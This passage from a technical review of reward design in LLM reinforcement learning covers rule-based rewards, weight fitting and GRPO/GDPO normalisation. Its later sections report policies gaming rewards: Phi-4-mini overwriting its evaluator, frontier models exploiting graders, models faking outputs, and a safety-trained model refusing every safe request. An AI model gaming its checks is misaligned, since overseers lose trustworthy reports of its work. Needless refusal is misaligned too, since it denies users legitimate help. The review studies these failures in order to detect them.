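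OpenAI's larger internal evaluation shows the same trade-off. RBR-PPO kept 94.0% of responses free of disallowed content and answered 95.0% of safe requests, compared with 99.0% and 84.4% for Human-PPO. This evaluation uses new prompts and no fitted weights, but it relies on the same kind of grader as the reward. If the grader consistently misses some kind of unsafe answer, the policy can earn reward for it and the evaluation will miss it too.

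### Which parts of the method matter

The team tested variants on a smaller policy, trained with about 0.5% of the largest model's compute. The table uses the internal evaluation. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the first two column headings for most of these runs, so the figures here follow its text.)

| Reward on safety prompts | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
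|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness model + fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness model + hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Helpfulness model + hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted rules only | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 92.7 |
| Model with human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
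| Model with human safety data + fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9 |
| Model with outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0% | 87.7 |
| Model with outdated safety data + fitted rules | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% | 94.2 |

The hand-set weights apply only to the five classes and run from 1 for an ideal response, through ⅓ and −⅓, to −1 for a disallowed one. Fitting the weights gave the best F1 of the three options, but its lead of 1.0 over the smaller hand-set weights is close to the standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9. The difference in refusal style is much clearer. With the smaller hand-set weights, hardly any refusals were ideal, probably because the reward model's higher scores for longer refusals outweighed a penalty of less than a point. Multiplying the weights by 10 mostly solved that, but it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as safer. A developer who cares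 more about safety than helpfulness might prefer these larger weights to the fitted ones.

Removing the learned score on safety prompts made the policy refuse slightly more safe requests and left it about as safe. The rules were most useful when combined with an over-cautious reward model. Adding them to the reward model trained with human safety data raised the share of safe requests answered by 16 points but lowered safety by 3 points. Both measures improved when the rules were added to the reward model trained with outdated safety data.

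The method depends on a good grader. Average accuracy on the propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% for the four grader sizes, from smallest to largest, on the same labelled set used to refine the prompts. The smallest grader was less accurate than random guessing, and its 2% accuracy on insulting language suggests that it labelled almost every response as insulting. Even so, the rewards fitted to its features misordered only 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals. A weight can make use of any feature that varies with quality, even if the grader's yes-or-no answers are wrong. For safe requests, however, the rewards based on this grader misordered 32.7% of comparisons.

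Policies trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests, while their safety stayed about the same. Accuracy on single propositions didn't always rise with grader size. The second-smallest grader recognised a statement of inability to comply with 94% accuracy, but the next larger one was only 29% accurate. A developer who changes the grader therefore has to test the prompts again on each proposition.

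The mix of prompts matters as well as the weights. Adding prompts that call for a hard refusal made the policy safer but also more prone to over-refusal. Soft refusals were poor in style at first because there was only about one prompt calling for them for every four safe requests. Increasing the number of these prompts to match the safe requests improved the style without worsening the other measures.

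### How a gap in the labels made a model refuse everything

The first model that OpenAI trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, and so got a perfect safety score. The team traced the problem to its instructions. It had asked annotators to collect varied responses, but hadn't told them how often the responses to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, and good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one across the whole dataset.

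The reward model learned from these examples to score refusals highly almost regardless of the request. On safe prompts, a needless refusal scored nearly as high as a helpful answer, so the policy could do well with one stock refusal. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet their imbalance was enough to ruin the policy. The team noticed only after the reinforcement learning run.

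To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again to produce the Human-PPO model in the comparisons above. It still refused 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation, though further rounds of correction might have lowered that figure. The experiment therefore compares the rules with one particular set of human labels.

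A rule-based reward avoids this kind of gap because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one. But this works only if the request has been correctly classified as safe. The team assigned response types automatically, and human labels differed from about 15% of the "comply" labels and 10% of the "hard refusal" labels. On those prompts, the reward may enforce the wrong rules.

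OpenAI also tested whether human labels could work as well with equally little data. It cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the same number the researchers had labelled for the graders. F1 fell to 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the fitted rules. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison, but a reward model does seem to need far more examples than a grader that is given the written policy.

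### Extracting the rules from preferences

OpenAI's method depends on people being able to write down what they want. *AutoRule* instead derives the rules from preference data. DeepSeek-R1 was given 256 pairs of responses, with the preferred response in each pair marked, and reasoned about why it was better. It then extracted rules from each chain of reasoning and merged the duplicates. Merging typically reduces the number of rules to 1% to 2% of the original. One of the remaining rules requires "conciseness by eliminating redundancy".

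Every rule has the same weight, and only the overall scale is set by hand. In the main runs, the fraction of rules met was multiplied by 10 and then reduced by 7.5 to bring it into the range of the learned score. Breaking one rule out of ten therefore lowered the reward by 1 point, compared with 0.1 in the unscaled formula described earlier.

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.6%. GRPO with the same learned reward model and no rules reached 15.1%, or 16.8% with settings tuned to limit length. Taking the rules from the final explanation instead of the reasoning gave a lower win rate of 19.7%.

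Much of the gain may come from instructing the verifier, a small Llama model, to pass a response on a rule only if the response was also concise. The paper tested two reduced versions. At least one omits this instruction, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which parts each version lacks. Both scored about the same as the baselines, at 14.5% and 16.5%, so the rules by themselves may add little beyond a preference for short answers.

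Rules derived from preferences can also inherit the faults of those preferences. If *AutoRule* had used the self-harm rankings in OpenAI's experiment, it could have produced a rule that favours US hotline numbers. But a developer reading the list of rules could spot and delete it, whereas the same bias would be much harder to find inside a reward model.

### Weights from the spread of the ratings

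Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights without any fitting. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and trained a reward model with one output per rule. They then measured the entropy H of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if a rule gives every response the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is proportional to

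exp(−H_k / τ)

with τ set to 2. For two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. A smaller τ would widen the gap.

The method relies on a negative correlation between a rule's entropy and how often its ratings agreed with human preferences, which was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. On the safety part of RewardBench, the entropy weights ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, overall accuracy was 83.1% with entropy weights and 77.7% with equal weights.

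Entropy can be a poor guide to a rule's accuracy, though. If half of all responses are unsafe, a rule that identifies them perfectly splits its ratings evenly and so has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. A rule that rates every response the same has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule would get almost no weight in an ordinary fit, but the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher. The correlation between entropy and accuracy could vanish with other rules or data, and a developer needs labelled pairs to check.

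*ENCORE* also doesn't show that entropy weights beat OpenAI's method. The paper lists that method among those with equal weights, but OpenAI fitted its weights, and the experiments don't test fitted weights. They also test only the reward model, not a policy trained with it, so it is unknown whether the extra 3 points of accuracy would make a model safer.

### What has extended or replaced the 2024 method

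Some later work builds the separate criteria into the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, first combined a preference model with a separate model that rated attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The combined score was worse than the preference model alone at picking the best of many responses, because the attribute model was weak. They then trained one network to produce both kinds of score. Its preference score alone worked about as well as the average of the two, so scoring no longer required weights. A larger reward model judged the responses in these tests, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the same ones.

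Other researchers use a new list of rules for each problem instead of one list for all problems. *AutoRubric* (2026) finds the reasoning steps that a model's successful solutions to a problem share, turns them into a rubric, and rewards those steps together with the final answer. This needs no human labels, but the model must already be able to solve the problem some of the time.

OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. The 2024 rules first classify each request as one to refuse or one to answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI used the safe-completion reward, which instead favours whatever help the model can safely give. It is unclear whether OpenAI still fits weights to individual propositions.

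## How normalisation changes the weight of each signal

OpenAI fitted its weights for training with PPO. The same weights can have a different effect with GRPO, which rescales the combined reward within each group of responses. For a rule result r with weight w₁ and a learned score s with weight w₂, the advantage of a response is

A = [w₁ · (r − mean(r)) + w₂ · (s − mean(s))] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the combined reward within the group. The pull of each signal depends on its weight multiplied by its own standard deviation in that group. This product is the signal's effective weight, while the number the developer chose is its nominal weight. A format check with a nominal weight of 10 has an effective weight of zero in any group where every response passes it.

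Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that when two signals have equal nominal weights, the more variable one correlates more strongly with the advantage. If the signals are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. They saw this effect when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score, which varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Japanese. In one case it returned a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

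### Why passing two checks can earn no more than passing one

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and two rule checks each give a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1, which GRPO normalises to advantages of −1 and +1. If the second response passes both checks instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

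This example comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, though they use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives ±0.71. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), was developed at NVIDIA and normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. Passing one check therefore gives −1 and +1, while passing both gives −2 and +2. GDPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which stops the updates from growing with the number of rewards. In a batch with equal numbers of these two groups, the final advantages are ±0.63 and ±1.26. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published four months earlier, also normalises each reward separately but has no batch step.

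Separate normalisation also changes how much each check counts relative to the others. If one of four responses passes only check A, two pass only check B and one fails both, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.58. Before the batch step, GDPO gives +0.73 to the response that passed A and +0.42 to each response that passed B. The more uneven the split between passes and failures on a check, the more a pass or failure on it counts. A developer who meant the two checks to be worth the same may not want this.

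With equal weights, GDPO provides no learning signal when three responses each pass exactly one check, two of them A and one B, contrary to another claim by Liu and colleagues. Each response's advantage on A is the exact opposite of its advantage on B, so the two cancel.

### NVIDIA's results

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, maths and coding. In tool calling, the model chooses software functions and fills in their arguments, and the rewards were for correct calls and correct format. In maths, the rewards were for correct answers and for staying within a limit of 4,000 tokens. In coding, they were for the share of tests passed and, for programs that passed every test, staying within the limit. Some coding runs added a reward for code that ran without errors. The table shows a selection of the results, with GRPO's before GDPO's.

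| Task and model | Accuracy or tests passed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% → 32.8% | Correct format 76.3% → 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% → 40.9% | Correct format 81.6% → 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% → 29.4% | Too long 10.8% → 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% → 53.1% | Too long 2.1% → 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% → 56.9% | Too long 2.5% → 0.1% |
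| CodeContests, two rewards | 63.2% → 65.8% | Too long 14.2% → 14.3% |
| CodeContests, three rewards | 65.6% → 65.6% | Too long 19.3% → 15.8%; errors 3.9% → 2.5% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. In maths, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks). It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and level in one. On AIME, training with either method lowered the accuracy of all three models, because the length reward made them cut their reasoning short.

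Programs supplied every reward in these experiments. They therefore say little about what happens when one of the signals is a learned score.

### When tiny differences drive a full-sized update

Two responses almost never get exactly the same learned score. Suppose four answers have learned scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, and the combined reward is r + s. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.03 between the highest and lowest means that only about 51 people in 100 would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The table shows the advantages if all four answers pass the rule check, and if only the two with the lowest learned scores pass.

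| Learned score | All pass, GRPO | Only 0.70 and 0.71 pass, GRPO | Only 0.70 and 0.71 pass, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1.34 | +0.99 | −0.34 |
| 0.71 | −0.45 | +1.01 | +0.55 |
| 0.72 | +0.45 | −1.01 | −0.55 |
| 0.73 | +1.34 | −0.99 | +0.34 |

When all four answers pass, the rule result cancels out and GRPO scales up the tiny differences in learned score into full-sized advantages. The policy then learns to avoid the answer that scored 0.70 about as strongly as it would avoid a wrong answer on another prompt. When two pass and two fail, a gap of 0.01 in the learned score changes the advantage by only 0.02, compared with 0.89 when all four pass. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, attributes this difference to the division by σ, which amounts to weighting each group by 1/σ. That weight is about 89 for the group where all pass and about 2 for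 the mixed group.

Separate normalisation makes this worse because it also stretches the learned scores in mixed groups. In the last column, a wrong answer gets +0.34 and a correct one gets −0.34 because of a 0.03-point difference in learned score. The batch step doesn't help, since it divides every advantage by the same positive number and so doesn't change their signs.

The learned score's influence also grows as the policy improves, even if the reward weights stay fixed. If each response has a 90% chance of passing, every response passes in about 19% of groups of 16, and at 95% this rises to 44%. As with HERO's score bands, the same problem arises on prompts where every response fails, which are most common early in training.

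Opposing signals can also shrink σ. If the learned score favours wrong answers by about as much as the rule favours correct ones, the totals end up close together, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest change is to drop the division by σ. The four passing answers then get advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, and passing two checks gives twice the advantage of passing one. But this only changes the weight of one group relative to another. Within a group, σ divides every signal equally, so removing it still leaves a signal with a small range with little weight. In NVIDIA's tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Without the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format.

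A developer can instead measure each signal's mean and standard deviation once before training and use those values throughout. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on the Japanese translation task and saw no reward hacking, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. The method needs an extra pass over the data, and the values may not suit a different domain.

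Many developers filter out groups in which every response gets the same reward, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls zero-variance prompts. Once a learned score is part of the total, this filter stops working, because totals of 1.70 and 1.71 are not identical. The filter then has to use the rule result alone or require a minimum spread in the learned score. Filtering on the rule result alone discards every group in which all responses pass, and wastes the compute spent generating them. In those groups, a learned score could teach the policy to prefer a clear solution to a merely correct one.

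A related fix is to enlarge the small constant ε that most implementations add to σ to avoid dividing by zero. With an ε of 0.1, the answer that scored 0.73 would get +0.13 instead of +1.34. An ε of 0.0001 would make almost no difference.

Other methods replace the denominator. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) normalises each signal separately and then weights it by its standard deviation in the group, so that signals with little variation count less. This weighting cancels the separate normalisation and leaves the ordinary weighted sum divided by the sum of the signals' standard deviations, so the balance between signals is the same as in GRPO. If only one signal varies, it still gets full-sized advantages. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum by a number that depends only on how strongly the signals correlate, not on how widely they vary.

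Applied to the two examples above, the formulas give these advantages for the better response:

| Method | Passes one check, other response passes none | Passes both checks, other response passes none | Learned score 0.73, all four pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Separate normalisation, before any batch step | 1 | 2 | 1.34 |
| No division by σ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.015 |
| DVAO | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
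| CorrGRPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Of these, only dropping the division handles both examples well, and it needs signals that are already on sensible scales.

The last option is to make one reward conditional on another, like the gates described earlier. Liu and colleagues first tried to reduce the influence of length on a 7-billion-parameter model by cutting the length reward's nominal weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. This had little effect because staying within the length limit was much easier than answering correctly. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. After this change, lowering the nominal weight steadily weakened the length constraint, as intended.

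Like any gate, conditioning makes errors in the rule check more harmful. It also doesn't help in groups where every response passes, because the learned score is still the only signal that varies.

### Does GDPO hold up in other experiments?

Other researchers have obtained very different results with GDPO. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to give correct and short answers, with two or three runs per method. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 33.2% with GRPO and 42.6% with GDPO, and GDPO also produced shorter answers. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

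Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with a correctness reward and a length reward, and GDPO made the model less accurate. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on the plain sum of the rewards and 13.4% after training with GDPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain sum reached 46.3% and GDPO 14.7%, although nearly all of GDPO's answers met the length limit. Normalising the rewards separately without the batch step did almost as well as the plain sum, at 38.8% for the smaller model and 45.4% for the larger, so the collapse probably has to do with the batch step or how they implemented it. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that some runs failed to converge without that step.

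*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' notes, also records four failed attempts with GDPO-style methods. None beat a single combined reward that counted the other signals only for correct answers. The notes are weak evidence against the method itself, because one attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable. However, the recommendation to make the other rewards conditional on correctness agrees with NVIDIA's own results on conditioning.

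Wang and colleagues criticise GDPO because a requirement keeps its influence even when the policy has nearly mastered it. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, separate normalisation gives the remaining one an advantage of −3.87 for format. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each signal's weight by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the signal's average over the batch as a fraction of its range. With γ at 0.75, averages of 0.95 for format and 0.40 for correctness would raise the weight of correctness relative to format about sixfold. SA-MRPO scored 49.9% in their comparison, but its answers were 76% longer than GDPO's, so part of the gain may come from shortening answers less. The untrained model scored 47.8%, with answers more than twice as long as SA-MRPO's.

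Another weakness of GDPO is that positive and negative advantages from different rewards can cancel when summed, as *GD²PO* (2026) points out. GD²PO discards responses on which the signals disagree strongly, but it scored 39.5% in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, lower than GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that normalising rewards separately is still a way of weighting them, so conflicting goals can still interfere.

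Ichihara and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments on combining a learned score with a rule. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a learned reward model that tends to prefer long answers, plus a rule that rewards answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the learned score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but a developer could also say that the policy learned almost nothing. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), GDPO combined a preference score and a pass-or-fail checklist better than a plain sum did, but the task was image generation.

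Fixing the reward can matter more than the choice of normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. A language-model judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 33.2% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time. When they added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, these rates rose to 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO, closing most of the gap.

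### What to log

The developer should record the standard deviation of each signal within each group, before any normalisation, along with σ for the combined reward. From the same numbers, the developer can compute each signal's share of the advantage. For the learned score s in a combined reward R, the share is

w₂ · Cov(s, R) / Var(R)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance, both within the group. The shares of all signals add up to 1, because, as Hu and colleagues note, the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. In one of their examples with three rewards, the variance of a single reward made up 91.1% of that sum.

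For the four answers above, the learned score's share is 100% when all of them pass the rule. In the mixed group, the rule's share is 102% and the learned score's is −2%, meaning the learned score moved in the opposite direction to the combined reward. With GDPO, the developer should calculate the shares from the normalised signals, which gives 50% each. An average over the batch would hide these differences, so it's better to log the shares separately for groups where all, some or none of the responses pass the rule.

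*GPDPO* (2026) defines the conflict rate as the share of responses that have a positive advantage on at least one signal and a negative one on another. In the mixed group it is 100%, because the learned score ranks both wrong answers above both correct ones. If the conflict rate is high in groups whose learned scores differ by only a few hundredths, separate normalisation is probably amplifying noise, and a minimum spread for the learned score is a better first fix than a new weight.

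## Detecting when the model games the combined reward

Logging each signal's share of the advantage shows which signal drives training, but not whether a higher reward still means a better response. The reward keeps rising even when the policy is gaming it, so developers can only detect the problem by comparing the reward with a measure of quality that isn't used in training.

### Over-optimising a learned score

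Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to systematically measure over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the trained models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the trained reward model kept rising, while its gold score rose at first and then fell.

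Ackermann and colleagues used a similar design in 2026 to find out when a reward model becomes less accurate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. After each reset, the reward climbed quickly, and the reward model became worse at predicting which of the policy's summaries the gold model would prefer. Its predictions improved once the reward levelled off. The size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, rose and fell with these errors.

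They also trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model. Without a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers rose only from 20.6% to 21.7%, even with early stopping, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's didn't improve. With the penalty, the win rates reached 27.6% for the larger model and 16.9% for the smaller one. The largest policy in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show how soon over-optimisation would appear in a much larger one.

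### How policies game rule checks

Models can game rule checks, according to the studies Gupta and Joshi collected. Developers often treat these checks as safe because flattery doesn't work on a program. An earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi cite also presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

In one case, models had to find a logical rule that explains a set of examples, but the checking program tested only the predicted labels. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The program's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. Like the flower-shop answer that printed its keywords and skipped the maths, these answers satisfied the literal check without doing the task.

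A coding agent may also be able to change the program that scores it. When Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite its evaluator, it exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of cases and solved only 1.2% of its programming problems. A policy can try to exploit the evaluator, fail, and return to ordinary solutions for a while before it succeeds, so the absence of successful exploits early in training is weak evidence of safety. Some larger models exploit their graders too. Across 13 frontier models, the exploit rate on tool-use tasks with scripted graders ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

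Rule checks resist gaming when the policy can't learn to produce the responses that the checks wrongly accept. The leaky Python tests described earlier accepted some buggy programs throughout training, but the policy didn't learn to write more of them.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors of their choosing to an otherwise perfect checker and tested how they affected training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, and both models initially answered about 20% of the problems correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems after 500 training steps.

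| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
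| Accepts any response naming a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and wrongly rejected formats mostly delayed learning. The exception was OLMo with half of its correct answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Longer training might have closed that gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

When the checker accepted approximate answers, training plateaued. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every response, so rewards within a group rarely differed and the policy had little left to learn from.

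The two trigger words led to different outcomes because they came with different behaviour. The polite word appeared at the start of mostly correct working. With the programming language's name, the policy began to write code that it couldn't run and then made up the output, so rewarding the word reinforced behaviour that produced wrong answers.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

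C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

where A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If four responses contain the trigger and three of those are correct, C is +1.15. If none of them is correct, C is −0.58.

They estimated C for three-word phrases from the untrained model's responses, then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative C tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them. For example, one phrase with a C of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of responses, and its model finished with a reward of 0.02. Another with a C of −0.14 appeared in 5.9%, and its model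 reached 0.89.

The overall error rate is a poor guide to these outcomes. A checker that accepted approximate answers only above the correct value, or only below it, made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. A one-sided error probably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. By contrast, when the programming-language trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost normally.

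Policies can also learn to avoid errors in strange ways. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both became more accurate, but a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour.

The main outcomes held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the experiments covered only one arithmetic task with artificial errors. The results also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the name of the programming language during training, so it learned normally despite the error involving that name. But it collapsed at most settings of the approximate-answer error, which had only caused a plateau in the other models.

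### When effort moves to the cheaper signal

A combined reward can fail even when each of its signals is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school-level maths with separate rewards for correct answers and correct format. The policy optimised mainly for format and reached 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularisation, a remedy described below, it reached 56.2% but followed the format slightly less well.

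A likely reason is that the format reward varies within groups more often than the correctness reward. The model answered 3.0% of the problems correctly before training, so only about 39% of groups of 16 responses would contain a correct answer. If half of the responses have the right format, nearly every group contains both passes and failures on format, so the policy gets far more practice at formatting than at maths.

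The model can also shift effort from hard prompts to easy ones. In one training run on competition maths with a rule-based check, accuracy on the hardest categories fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. These changes are small and would not show up in an average over all problems.

A response can score well on a rubric by meeting easy criteria while missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a response to a medical emergency that recommends calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised the share of criteria the policy met, but its responses became less appropriate than the untrained model's when measured by physician-written criteria not used in training. Grouping the same criteria and requiring all of those in a group to be met recovered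 a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none of it.

### Lenient judges and lopsided rubrics

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each response met. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

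Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

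Part of the rise may come from genuine improvements running out, since the measure covers only new credits. But quality also fell on a separate test, HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge improved until the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the stronger one made only about a seventh as many. They credited a criterion when the response met just one part of it, only implied the required content, or covered a related topic. A developer can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria into separate parts for the judge. The reward can still require the response to meet every part, as in the grouped rubrics of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

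Using a stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. When the frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

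The rubrics rewarded adding content much more than avoiding errors. Criteria for including content carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Each setting had only one training run. Model judges compared the responses, and patients or doctors might weigh completeness and length differently.

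A noisy judge can also make the reward unstable. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show people wearing a chosen garment. Many different images can be correct, so they had no ideal answer on which to base a rubric. The rubric reward fluctuated widely. With photos of garments worn by another person, the average error score rose from 5.49 before training to 5.53 after it (lower is better).

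A reward calculated from a judge's explicit lists of errors fell early in training. The lists were inconsistent. In the worst case, the judge listed no errors for one image and seventeen for an almost identical one. Training improved steadily when the judge counted errors internally and returned only scores. You can test for this kind of noise simply by having the judge score the same responses twice. For example, the small judge in *AutoRule* gave its more common verdict only about 83% of the time when asked repeatedly.

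### Does a rule check anchor a learned score?

Developers often add a rule check to keep a learned score from being gamed. Testing whether this works requires three runs from the same starting point: one with the rule alone, one with the learned score alone and one with both. Tao and colleagues ran all three on maths, and their score bands beat each signal alone. OpenAI made the same comparison with its small safety policy and found that the combination had a higher F1 than either part, but a language model graded its rules.

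Most other experiments leave out one of the three runs. *Tulu 3* and Pyatkin and colleagues compared the combination with the rule alone and reached opposite conclusions about whether the learned score helps. *AutoRule* compared the combination with the learned score alone and reported less reward hacking over two rounds of training, again with model-graded rules. Final scores also don't show whether the learned score would have drifted in a longer run.

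A rule check can only protect the quality it measures, so a format check does not protect correctness. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a language-model judge and seem to have kept the format check. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fill its responses with brackets and tags that disrupted the judge's grading, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%.

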